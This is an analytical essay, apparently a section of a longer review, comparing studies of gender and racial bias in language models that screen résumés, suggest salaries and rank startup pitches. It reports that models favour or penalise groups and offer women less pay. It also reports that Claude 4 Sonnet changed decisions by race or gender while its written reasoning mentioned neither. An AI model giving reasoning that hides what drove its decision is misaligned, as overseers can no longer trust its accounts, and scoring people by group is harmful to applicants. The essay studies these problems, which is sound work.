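Gao and colleagues' results also may not apply to the way an employer would use a model. Their panel leans towards small, cheap models. Its only Anthropic models are the two Haiku models, and two of its four OpenAI models are "mini" versions. Size may matter, since Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B had no significant gap. The researchers also gave the models a job title but no job description. They switched off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning, the private working-out that some models do before answering, although an employer might well leave it on.

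In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that the reversal appeared when they made their test more realistic. They used real résumés from information technology and always instructed the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. All three objections would matter more if the added realism had made the reversal disappear.

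The models included GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, so the pattern isn't limited to small models. The company description came from Meta's careers page, which contains a lot of language about people from all backgrounds, but deleting those phrases made little difference.

Reasoning had a less predictable effect. With the Meta description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered yes or no directly. The gap disappeared when they had to reason step by step first, but returned when the prompt also required them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. We therefore can't tell from Gao and colleagues' test whether GPT-5.4-mini would be just as neutral with its reasoning on.

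More information about the candidate doesn't seem to remove the preference for women either. Wang and colleagues cut the résumés to roughly 10, 40 and 60 percent of their content. If the models had used gender to fill in missing information, the gap should have shrunk as the résumés got longer. The gap didn't change significantly for eight of the ten models.

The preference for women extends beyond American résumés. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format, gave them Japanese names and wrote the instructions in Japanese. Across five models, women scored an average of 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o showed the clearest preferences. Llama 3.3 70B's preference was not statistically significant, so the researchers' statement that all five models were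 biased is slightly too strong.

The reversal has limits outside the hiring decision. The embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested mostly favoured white names. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice involving a named person, such as how to negotiate the price of a car. They found that the advice disadvantaged names associated with women and racial minorities, and Black women's names most of all. A model that favours a group when it screens résumés may still disadvantage that group in other tasks.

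### Higher scores for women, lower scores for Black men

The largest study to contradict the reversal on race is *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), by An, Huang and colleagues. They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs and asked GPT-3.5 to score each from 0 to 100. They drew the work experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions, so the comparison relies on random assignment, as in the human experiments, rather than on pairs of identical résumés.

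They then estimated how each group's scores compared with those of white men, and how often each group would score at least 80, which about 35 percent of candidates did.

| Group | Average score compared with white men | Chance of scoring 80 or more compared with white men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |

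An average loss of 0.3 points out of 100 can still affect who is selected, because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. The average could mean that about 6 in 100 Black men lost five points and the rest lost nothing. If the cutoff were 80, those who dropped from 80 to 75 would no longer qualify.

The researchers later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. Their summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models scored women higher. It is less clear about Black men, stating in one place that most of the models scored them lower than white men and in another that the pattern was consistent across all five.

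Differences in what the studies compare partly explain how these models can penalise Black men when so many of Gao and colleagues' models favour Black candidates. In An and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5, Black women scored 0.156 points higher than white women, and Black men scored 0.303 points lower than white men. These differences average −0.074, so Black candidates as a whole seem to face almost no penalty. Gao and colleagues report only a combined race gap for men and women, which could hide the same split. They tested the four combinations of race and gender needed to check this, but did not publish the results separately.

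A yes-or-no test also misses any preference that doesn't move a candidate across the model's threshold, whereas an average score reflects changes anywhere on the scale.

These differences might reconcile the race results. GPT-3.5's overall racial bias runs in the same direction in both studies, though An and colleagues' figure is tiny and only marginally significant. The differences don't explain the gender results so easily. Splitting the results by race can't turn a preference for women into one for men, because GPT-3.5 favoured both Black and white women over white men in An and colleagues' data. Adding a full job advertisement to the prompt didn't change this pattern, so Gao and colleagues' missing job descriptions are probably not the reason either. The threshold, the model version and the choice of names remain possible explanations, but nobody has tested them side by side.

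### What a small gap does to 10,000 applicants

Suppose 10,000 equally qualified people apply for jobs, half from each of the two groups being compared. The table applies the published gaps to that pool. The counts are approximate because Gao and colleagues round their yes rates.

| Evaluator | Yes to white or male applicants | Yes to Black or female applicants | Difference | Lower rate divided by higher |
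|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment, race | 1,255 | 1,150 | 105 more white applicants | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, race | 4,603 | 4,497 | 106 more white applicants | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, race | 2,025 | 2,175 | 150 more Black applicants | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, race | 3,897 | 3,904 | 7 more Black applicants | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, gender | 1,105 | 1,395 | 290 more women | 0.79 |

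The human employers and GPT-3.5-turbo differ by a single applicant in the fourth column, but they aren't making the same kind of selection. GPT-3.5-turbo advances 9,100 of the 10,000 people. An employer with 500 interview slots would have to cut that list again, and the audit doesn't measure how biased the model would be in the second cut.

American regulators tend to look at the last column. Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate raises concern about adverse impact if it falls below 80 percent of the rate for the most selected group. In Gao and colleagues' panel, only Claude 3 Haiku's treatment of men would fail. But the human employers would also pass, so passing is not much reassurance. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' version of the ratio flagged fewer models than their statistical tests did, and the tests also flagged everything that the ratio flagged.

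An and colleagues' estimates imply that, in a pool with 2,500 people in each of four groups, about 907 Black women, 899 white women, 864 white men and 829 Black men would score above the cut of 80. An audit by race alone would show 1,736 Black applicants and 1,763 white applicants above the cut, a gap of about half a percentage point. It would not show that the shortfall is entirely among Black men, since slightly more Black women than white women make the cut.

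The researchers' national figures are much less reliable. In the VoxDev article, they estimate that the biases could still affect about 820,000 white women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men if AI screening were limited to entry-level jobs. Dividing 820,000 by 1.4 percent gives almost 59 million, roughly the number of white women in the American labour force. Most of them are not applying for an entry-level job at any given time.

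### Is a reversal unfair?

Gao and colleagues argue that a screener that systematically favours any group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. Wang and colleagues connect their results to disparate treatment, the legal term for treating someone worse because of a trait such as gender. Tamkin and colleagues set out to reduce discrimination in both directions. On this view, a white man who is turned down while an identical Black woman advances has the same complaint as a Black applicant who is turned down while an identical white applicant advances.

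The counterargument is that a screening model's reversed bias may offset discrimination by people at other stages of hiring. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B advances 43.5 percent of Black applicants and 40.5 percent of white ones. If human interviewers then hire 18.6 percent of the Black candidates and 20 percent of the white ones, both groups have about an 8.1 percent chance of getting the job. With a neutral model and the same interviewers, Black applicants would have had a lower chance than white ones. An and colleagues make a milder version of this argument when they write that GPT has the potential to mitigate gender bias, though not necessarily racial bias.

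Identical résumés may also not show equal ability. If schools and past employers held a Black applicant to a higher standard, she may have needed more ability to build the same record. Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal rests on this logic, which implies that a fair judge of ability might sometimes rate her higher. But nobody has shown that the models' preferences follow this logic, and a bonus for the name alone would go equally to applicants who had faced no such barrier.

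The offsetting argument holds only if the two biases are about the same size and affect the same people, and there is little reason to expect either. Kline and colleagues found that discrimination against Black applicants is concentrated in a minority of companies. A model that gave Black applicants the same advantage everywhere would do too little at those companies and create a new disadvantage for white applicants at many others. If An and colleagues are right, such a model might not help Black men at all.

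For women, the disadvantage that needs offsetting may be in pay, and the models may add to it. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked several older models whether they would hire a candidate and, separately, what they would pay. Overall, the models were 14.46 percent more likely to hire a woman than an identical man, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. Across all industries, the gap in offers was under three cents on the dollar, far smaller than the actual US pay gap of about 16 cents.

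Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar pay gap in five models, each tested as both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. The male version of a résumé got a salary estimate 1 to 3 percent higher in all ten combinations. Some of this gap came from the researchers' wording, which described men in terms such as "technical lead" and women in terms such as "people manager". When the wording was identical, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models tested as the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four tested as the senior expert. One of the five models was GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' callback test. An employer that used it for both tasks might interview more women but offer them lower salaries than men.

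A preference that an employer chooses also differs from one it doesn't know about. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the race or gender changed, and neither appeared in its written reasoning. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, the Texas study's researchers caution against treating the reversal as a "fairness fix" because it may be an overcorrection with its own undesirable effects.

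A company that deliberately corrected for discrimination would have to decide how large the correction should be, check whom it helped and be ready to defend it. Nobody has made that decision for these models. An employer that replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.4-mini would probably lose the preference for Black and female candidates without knowing it had existed.

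## The view that averages hide a different bias in each occupation

Gao and colleagues report one average gender gap per model, and GPT-5.4-mini's is about a tenth of a percentage point. An average this close to zero may mean that the model treats men and women alike in every job, or that it favours men in some jobs and women in others, so that the gaps cancel out.

People who hold the occupation view argue that gender gaps often cancel out in the average, because models penalise women in occupations with few women and men in occupations with few men. This is still a kind of "bias in, bias out", but the model copies the division of labour between the sexes rather than a general preference for men. The view also fits Kline and colleagues' gender results, in which some companies favoured men, others favoured women, and the average gap was almost zero.

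### How two biases can add up to zero

Suppose an auditor gives a model 1,000 pairs of applications for electrician jobs and 1,000 pairs for nursing jobs. The two applications in each pair are identical except that one is from a man and the other is from a woman.

| Occupation | Only the man got a yes | Only the woman got a yes | Gap in points | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 70 | 30 | +4 | 15.2 |
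| Nurses | 30 | 70 | −4 | 15.2 |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.0 |

In either occupation alone, the statistic is far above the 3.84 threshold. When the two are pooled, the gaps cancel and the results look like those of a fair model that tosses a coin on borderline cases. A larger audit with the same mix of jobs would not change this. But a woman rejected for a job as an electrician does not benefit from the advantage other women have when they apply to be nurses.

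The average also depends on which jobs the auditor picks, so two careful researchers could publish opposite findings about the same model. With three electrician pairs for every nursing pair, the model shows a gap of 2 points in favour of men, but reversing the proportions produces a gap of 2 points in favour of women.

A rough formula helps to keep the general preference apart from the stereotyping. If *s* is the share of women in an occupation, the model's gap in that occupation might be

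gap = *a* + *b*(½ − *s*)

Here *a* is the model's general preference, positive if it favours men, and *b* is how strongly it follows the gender makeup of the occupation. If electricians are 10 percent women and nurses 90 percent, the example has *a* = 0 and *b* = 10.

If *a* is −5, the gaps become −1 for electricians and −9 for nurses. The model then favours women in both jobs, even though it stereotypes as strongly as before. The occupation view therefore claims both that *b* is positive and that *a* is small, and the evidence is better for one claim than for the other.

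### The Bocconi study

The main evidence is *Automating inequality?*, which researchers at Bocconi University in Milan published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) on 16 November 2026. They tested six models: OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, xAI's Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. According to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, the models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 American occupations, and the researchers changed only the applicant's gender. That is 60 résumés per model for each occupation. The researchers then had models score the candidates and suggest a salary.

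The team preregistered the project, recording its plan before running the experiment. This makes it harder to search the data for a striking result and then claim to have expected it. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), the registration, lists two main outcomes, gender differences in the résumés and in screening rates, and plans for 45,000 CVs. Its public part mentions "various occupations" but contains no prediction that the gap will change direction with the share of women in an occupation, and it lists no outcome for pay. The full analysis plan is not public. The preregistration therefore lends more support to the general search for gender gaps than to the finding that their direction varies with the share of women.

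When the models wrote résumés for women, they more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a classifier to guess whether a model had written each résumé for a man or a woman. It guessed correctly 81 percent of the time.

Random guessing would be right half the time with equal numbers of men and women, so the two sets of résumés clearly differ. The women's résumés aren't necessarily worse, since a classifier can also pick up harmless differences in wording. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) adds that the figure applies to the experimental texts and doesn't measure how well an employer could guess a real applicant's gender. The differences shrank when the researchers supplied details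 of the candidate's education and experience, which left the models less to make up.

A study in Nature, which Stanford (2025) summarises, found that when ChatGPT wrote résumés for hypothetical men and women, it made the women younger and less experienced. It also rated older men higher, even though it had started from the same information.

When models screened résumés, women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10 percent of the jobs. In occupations where women hold more than 80 percent, they scored higher than men by about the same amount. Averaged across all occupations, the difference almost disappeared.

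A woman who uses a model to write her résumé can lose points because of her gender label or because of the text. Let *S*(W, w) be the score for a résumé that a model wrote for a woman, submitted as a woman's, and *S*(M, m) the score for a man's résumé submitted as a man's. Then *S*(W, m) is the score for the woman's text with a man's label, and

*S*(W, w) − *S*(M, m) = [*S*(W, w) − *S*(W, m)] + [*S*(W, m) − *S*(M, m)]

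The left-hand bracket is the effect of changing the label while keeping the text the same, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of changing the text while keeping the label the same. The Bocconi researchers found that both mattered. An ordinary paired test keeps the text the same, so it measures only the effect of the label and would understate the disadvantage of a woman whose résumé a chatbot wrote.

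The researchers also simulated a first screening of candidates. In occupations with under 10 percent women, a woman's chance of passing was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. A small difference in scores can have this effect if many candidates are close to the cutoff. For example, if the average score were 80 out of 100, a 2.7 percent difference would be about 2 points. The pass rate would then fall by 4.8 percentage points if roughly 5 in 100 candidates would otherwise have cleared the cutoff by less than 2 points.

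A gap of 4.8 points matters more when fewer people pass. If 50 percent of the men pass, 45.2 percent of the women do, and the ratio of 0.90 satisfies the four-fifths rule. If 20 percent of the men pass, 15.2 percent of the women do, and the ratio of 0.76 fails it. The gap is more than twice the racial gap that Kline and colleagues found among employers, but it comes from a simulation and applies only to the most male-dominated occupations.

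**Suggesting a salary.** The pay gap did not cancel out across occupations. When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the models suggested on average 1.6 percent less for women, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations where the real pay gap is especially large. When a name signalled gender instead, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 suggested more. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School notes in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that these gaps are far smaller than the real one. They could still matter to an applicant who takes the model's figure as a neutral estimate and asks for less.

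### Why simple instructions don't fix it

The Bocconi researchers tested whether an employer could correct the bias by adding an instruction to the prompt. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed little, and asking them to favour women overshot by more than 20 percent of the score, over seven times the gap in the most male-dominated occupations.

A weaker instruction to favour women wouldn't have worked either. Women needed higher scores in the most male-dominated occupations and lower scores in the most female-dominated ones. An instruction that raises their scores in every occupation changes *a* in the formula, but the problem is in *b*, so it reduces the bias in the first group and increases it in the second.

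Carrasco Farré wants auditors to check each occupation separately, because auditors who check only averages would approve a system that they shouldn't. He is right about the averages, but checking each occupation takes a lot of data. By the same calculation as for the 2-point gap earlier, an auditor needs about 500 pairs to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 4-point gap when one pair in ten is discordant. Testing 98 occupations would therefore take about 49,000 pairs per model, and at the 5 percent level about five of the 98 tests would raise a false alarm even for a fair model. Grouping occupations by their share of women requires fewer pairs and tests the mirror pattern directly, but it would miss a bias specific to one occupation.

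He also says that a model can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. The figures for the most segregated occupations don't show that a model is unfair in every occupation. If the gap favours men at one end of the range and women at the other, it probably passes through zero somewhere in between, so a model may treat men and women about equally in jobs with a mixed workforce.

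### India: the same stereotypes, very different averages

In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six open models 332,044 English-language job advertisements from an Indian government portal. For each advertisement, they asked every model whether "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", who were equally qualified, should get the interview. The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which the paper calls mid-sized but is small by 2026 standards.

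The models followed gender stereotypes, tending to choose men for construction and women for personal care. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that the wording of the advertisement also affected Llama-3.1's choices. The model was more likely to choose the woman when an advertisement mentioned career counselling, writing or recruitment, and less likely when it mentioned coding, hardware or finance. Even within computing, typing and basic word processing were associated with women and big data with men. Individual words accounted for nearly half of the variation in the model's choices on advertisements held back for testing.

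But the models' average biases were far from zero. Ministral chose the woman 1.4 percent of the time, Gemma 87.3 percent, and Llama-3.1, the most balanced, 41.0 percent. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Because the models were forced to choose, these percentages are weak evidence of how large a gap they would show on real résumés. Still, the six models differed in which sex they preferred overall, even though they all read the same advertisements.

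Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi then removed the overall preference by adjusting each model's threshold until it chose women exactly half the time. They measured the remaining differences between occupations with the dissimilarity index, the share of women who would have to change occupation for women and men to be distributed the same way. If a model picks women for 40 of 100 electrician jobs and 60 of 100 nursing jobs, 20 of its 100 women would have to move, so the index is 20 percent. Across the six models, the index ranged from 21 percent for Granite and Qwen to 38 percent for Gemma, which had also favoured women most before the adjustment.

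Forcing the overall rate to 50 percent didn't equalise pay either. For most models, the jobs that went to women had lower advertised wages, by about 9 percent with Llama-3.1 and 57 percent with Ministral. With Llama-3, advertised wages were about 16 percent higher in the jobs that went to women.

The experiment also shows that a prompt can move the average without reducing the stereotyping. When prompted to adopt a personality very open to new experience, Llama-3.1 chose the woman more than 95 percent of the time, but it divided the occupations more sharply between the sexes than before. With a disagreeable personality, it chose the woman only 11 percent of the time and divided the occupations less sharply. It also more often refused to choose, on the grounds that choosing would be discriminatory.

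### Mexico: stereotypes with an exception at the top

The Indian experiment used two labels instead of résumés. *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* (Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, 2026) uses 14,100 artificial Mexican CVs, 2,350 for each of six occupations. GPT-4o scored each CV from 1 to 10, once as a man's and once as a woman's, with only the first name and stated gender changed. It read the CVs in batches of ten, so a CV's score could depend partly on the others in its batch. The researchers reshuffled the batches and the order within them so that these effects would average out.

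In a paired test with full CVs, GPT-4o scored men higher for truck driver and software developer jobs, and women higher for nursing and primary school teaching jobs. The occupation view predicts this pattern, but GPT-4o also scored women higher for chief financial officer jobs, which men dominate.

In a study cited by Cruz and colleagues, undergraduates in Mexico ranked fictitious candidates and preferred men as financial managers and accountants and women as cleaners (Carrillo-Viramontes et al., 2024). GPT-4o, judging different CVs, favoured women for senior finance jobs. If it simply reflected local attitudes, or who holds the job, it should have favoured men. GPT-4o may favour women in prestigious office jobs and follow the stereotype elsewhere. However, software development is also well-paid office work and doesn't fit that pattern, and six occupations are too few to tell.

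### Does this explain why earlier studies disagree?

Carrasco Farré thinks averages hide a different bias in each occupation, because opposing effects offset each other and leave an average close to zero. Offsetting alone would produce findings of no bias. For audits to find bias in opposite directions, they would have to cover different jobs, and some earlier results fit this explanation. Gaebler and colleagues found that models favoured women for teaching jobs, which mostly go to women. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite an experiment by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which job descriptions in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT repeated this gendered framing when it evaluated candidates. They suggest that the direction of the bias may depend on the wording of the task and the advertisement.

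Other results don't fit the idea that models penalise women wherever they are few. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o had a significant bias against men in all three of their industries, including construction, although an industry isn't a single occupation and construction firms also employ accountants and office managers. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured women on résumés from information technology, another field with more men. Rozado's *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), the journal version of his two-résumé experiment, covered 70 professions and found that nearly all of 22 models preferred women. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also cite a 2023 experiment by Veldanda and colleagues that found no gender bias in teaching, construction or information technology.

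The mix of jobs also can't explain why models disagree within a single audit. Gao and colleagues gave every model the same postings and candidates, yet GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men and Claude 3 Haiku favoured women. *FAIRE* (2025), which had models score and rank résumés from several professions, found a similar split. When models ranked a male and a female version of a résumé, GPT-4o-mini put the woman first about three times in four (average rank 1.25 for women and 1.75 for men). Claude 3.5 Haiku put the man first more often (1.37 for men and 1.63 for women).

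The models themselves must differ to produce these disagreements. The simplest reading is that many models stereotype by occupation, so *b* is usually positive, but that they also have general preferences of different sizes and directions. Small averages like those of the six Bocconi models can then hide opposite gaps in different occupations, while a model with a strong preference for women may favour them even as electricians, though less than as nurses. The occupation view and the reversal view would then be compatible for gender, with each describing some models better than others. A proper test would need an audit that reports both *a* and *b* for each model and keeps the test format and model version fixed.

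### Race is a different case

The Bocconi, Indian and Mexican experiments varied gender but not race, so they can't show whether racial gaps also cancel across occupations. There is some reason to doubt that they do. A penalty on the minority gender falls on women in some occupations and on men in others, but Black workers are a minority in nearly every American occupation. A model that penalised the racial minority in each occupation would therefore mark down Black applicants almost everywhere, and the penalty would appear in the average. However, none of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit clearly favoured white names.

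Racial gaps could still cancel out in the average if models favoured Black applicants in occupations where the share of Black workers is above the national average, and white applicants where it is below. Wilson and Caliskan split their race results by occupation and found that the embedding models they tested preferred white men's names to Black men's in all nine. But results from nine occupations and one family of models are weak evidence against this pattern, particularly for chatbots.

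## The view that models only avoid open discrimination: experiments with startup pitches

A model's average score for a group can hide opposite biases in different occupations. It can also hide differences between groups at the top and bottom of a ranking, which matter to startup founders because investors back only a few of the pitches they see.

In *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, Botelho and Wang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT models evaluate startup pitches. The models ranked minority founders last less often, but didn't pick them as winners more often. Botelho and Wang argue that the models suppress open discrimination without changing how they judge a pitch. They call this symbolic compliance, much like a company publishing an equal-opportunity policy without changing how it hires.

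If this view is right, the reversed bias that some hiring audits found may be superficial. A model could pass a name-swap test, or even slightly favour minority founders, and still leave in place whatever kept them from getting funded.

### Human investors have no single bias

The theory assumes there is a human bias for the model to hide. The callback experiments established racial bias in hiring, but the evidence of bias in how people judge founders is mixed.

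*Discrimination in the Venture Capital Industry* (Zhang, 2020) cites figures showing that in 2017 venture capitalists put 35 dollars into startups with male founding teams for every dollar they put into startups with female teams. Researchers can't tell from these totals how an investor would treat a man and a woman with the same idea, because startups differ in ways that researchers can't see and founders choose which investors to approach.

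For *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, Gornall and Strebulaev invented 50 promising startups and emailed 80,000 pitches to 28,000 venture capitalists and angels (individuals who invest their own money in young companies). They assigned each founder's gender and race at random. Women received 9 percent more interested replies than men with identical pitches, and Asian founders received 6 percent more than white founders.

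These are relative differences. Zhang puts the response rate to the emails at about 6.5 percent, so a 9 percent advantage is roughly half a percentage point. An interested reply is also only an early step toward an investment, and Gornall and Strebulaev suggest that future research should look at networks and in-person meetings instead.

Zhang objects that strong startups rarely raise money by emailing strangers, so the experiment mostly shows how investors treat struggling ones. To cover both strong and struggling startups, Zhang ran two experiments with a different design.

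In one experiment, investors rated randomly generated startup profiles. They knew the profiles were hypothetical, but accurate ratings helped an algorithm match them with real startups, so they had a reason to rate honestly. Zhang found no overall discrimination against minority founders. But as investors tired, their ratings of women's startups fell. By the end, they were 16.67 percent less likely to want to contact a startup led by a woman than a similar one led by a man, and they allotted the woman's startup 19.4 percent less funding. The bias appeared mainly among the most attractive startups, especially in technology.

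In the other, Zhang emailed pitches to more than 17,000 venture capitalists in March and April 2020. Only about 1 percent of such emails drew a response, so Zhang also tracked who opened them and how long they spent reading. Female and Asian names raised the opening rate by roughly 1 percent. But in March, as Covid-19 spread, investors spent 24 percent less time on emails from Asian founders than on emails from white founders. This difference began to reverse in April.

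Economists have a standard explanation for a bias that changes direction with quality. Suppose an investor thinks the average startup deserves 50 out of 100 and trusts first impressions of men more than those of women. Starting from 50, the investor moves 80 percent of the way towards the first impression for a man but only 60 percent for a woman. A pitch that looks like a 90 then gets 82 if a man presents it and 74 if a woman does, while a pitch that looks like a 20 gets 26 for a man and 32 for a woman. The investor penalises women with strong pitches and favours women with weak ones, without holding a low opinion of women in general. Zhang finds evidence for this sort of reasoning, but the effect of fatigue suggests that implicit bias also plays a part.

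Other research finds a preference for men or for masculine traits. In an earlier laboratory study, people preferred pitches delivered in a man's voice. *Looks Matter* reports that investors favour masculine faces in both male and female founders. *The Gendered Liability of Venture Novelty*, which combines data from the television programme Shark Tank with experiments, finds that investors judge novel ventures more harshly when women lead them.

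"Bias in, bias out" does not give a single prediction about founders, because a model could match the email experiments by favouring women or the rating experiment by marking women down on strong pitches. Unless researchers say beforehand which human behaviour they expect the model to copy, they could count almost any result as inherited. There is even less evidence for predicting how a model would treat Black founders, since Gornall and Strebulaev compared Asian founders with white ones, and Zhang says that a study of Black founders would need a different design.

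### Fewer last places, no more wins

Botelho and Wang gave GPT identical startup pitches and changed only the founder's name, which signalled gender and race. Across 26,000 evaluations, GPT did not systematically score underrepresented minorities lower.

The 2025 preprint of *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?* reported that GPT "even modestly supported" minority founders, mainly by avoiding negative outcomes. The later abstract drops the claim of modest support and adds the finding about wins.

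Both descriptions can fit the same data. The table shows an invented contest between five equally good pitches, one from a minority founder. If names made no difference, she would have a 20 percent chance of finishing in each place.

| Place | Name makes no difference | Fewer last places | Fewer last and second places |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 25% |
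| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Fifth | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Mean rank | 3.00 | 2.95 | 3.00 |

In the middle column, her chance of coming last falls from 20 to 15 percent, and her chance of coming fourth rises by the same five points. Her mean rank improves from 3.00 to 2.95, which is modest support. But she still wins one contest in five, so an investor who funds only the winner would be no more likely to fund her.

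The right-hand column shows a less benign pattern. She comes last less often but also second less often, and her mean rank is the same as if her name had made no difference. Botelho and Wang write that GPT avoided giving minority founders lower scores "primarily by reducing their likelihood of being ranked last". Taken literally, this means that GPT may have placed them lower elsewhere in the ranking, as in this column. Only the full distribution of ranks could show whether it did.

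A small change at one end of a ranking is also much easier to detect than its effect on the average. If the rankings were independent, researchers would need about 900 rankings per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop in last places from 20 to 15 percent. They would need about 12,000 per group for the same chance of detecting the change in mean rank from 3.00 to 2.95, so an audit that reported only average ranks could easily miss the drop in last places.

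The finding about wins needs the same caution. Detecting a rise in first places from 20 to 21 percent would take about 50,000 rankings, 25,000 for each group, which is nearly twice Botelho and Wang's 26,000 evaluations. The safer conclusion is that GPT gave minority founders no large advantage in winning, though it may have given them a small one.

Fewer last places could still help a founder if an investor uses the model only to remove the worst pitch, but not if the model picks the winner. Suppose the model removes the worst of the five pitches and the investor then picks one of the other four at random. With the middle column's figures, the minority founder avoids elimination 85 percent of the time instead of 80, and her chance of funding rises from 20 to 21.25 percent.

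"Underrepresented minorities" is also a broad category, so a combined result could hide a difference like the one between Black women and Black men in An and colleagues' scores.

### How GPT responds to a biased second opinion

Botelho and Wang ran "Second Opinion" experiments to find out why GPT ranks founders as it does. GPT evaluated pitches alongside inputs that simulated a biased human. Some inputs openly referred to the founder's identity, while others presented the bias as neutral business criticism. GPT corrected the open bias more readily, but its corrections were limited in size.

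To see what a partial correction means, suppose that GPT on its own would give a woman's pitch 7 out of 10, and that a biased reviewer has given it 4. GPT's final score might be

*F* = (1 − *w*) × 7 + *w* × 4

Here *w* is the weight GPT gives the reviewer's opinion. If GPT ignores the reviewer, *w* is 0 and the score is 7. If the reviewer writes that women can't run logistics companies, GPT might give that opinion a weight of one third and score the pitch 6. If the reviewer writes that the founder lacks the drive to expand, the weight might be two thirds and the score 5. These figures are invented, but their order matches what Botelho and Wang found.

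They interpret the difference as symbolic compliance, because GPT resists prejudice mainly when somebody states it openly. This would matter in practice because investors rarely say in writing that they distrust women. In *The Gendered Liability of Venture Novelty*, the bias appears as a judgement that women's novel ventures violate normal business practice, which would look like ordinary criticism in a reviewer's notes.

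But a fair evaluator would also treat the two kinds of comment differently. It would ignore a remark about women in general, which contains no information about the startup, but consider a remark about the founder's drive, which might be true, unless it had reason to suspect the reviewer. So a fair evaluator and a symbolically compliant one would both trust the business criticism more, as GPT did.

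GPT corrects only partly for open bias, which is harder to excuse because a fair judge would discard an opinion based only on the founder's sex or race. But GPT might be drifting towards any number in its prompt, whatever the reason given for it. The problem would then be suggestibility and have little to do with gender or race.

Two further comparisons would help separate these explanations. One is to attach the same business criticism to a white man's pitch. If GPT lowers his score by as much, it gives weight to such criticism whoever the founder is and isn't treating minority founders differently. The other is to show GPT the reviewer's past comments, in which he makes this criticism of nearly every woman and hardly any man. A competent and fair evaluator would then discount the criticism, but a model that responds only to openly prejudiced language would not.

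Whichever explanation is right, an investor who wants an independent second opinion should get the model's score before showing it anyone else's. In the example, GPT gives the pitch 7 if it hasn't seen the reviewer's comment, and the average of the two scores is 5.5. If GPT sees the business criticism first and gives 5, the average falls to 4.5.

### What else could produce these results?

Symbolic compliance is a claim about how a model arrives at its scores. The 2025 abstract contrasted a superficial response with "a genuine commitment to fairness", which is hard to test because a model's scores don't show whether it has commitments of any kind. The later abstract says that models suppress overt discrimination "without substantively altering evaluative logic". This claim can be tested in principle, because it implies that a model would judge minority founders differently if nothing triggered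 the suppression.

A model may be unable to tell biased criticism from sound criticism. Webster (2025) argues in *Fairness Is Not Enough* that auditors of résumé screening should check whether a model can evaluate résumés competently, as well as whether it is biased. Researchers could run the same check on pitches by planting a serious flaw in one, such as costs that will always exceed revenue, and seeing whether GPT marks it down. They could then attach the same criticism to the flawed pitch and to a sound one. If GPT accepts the criticism equally in both cases, its failure to correct disguised bias comes from poor judgement about business.

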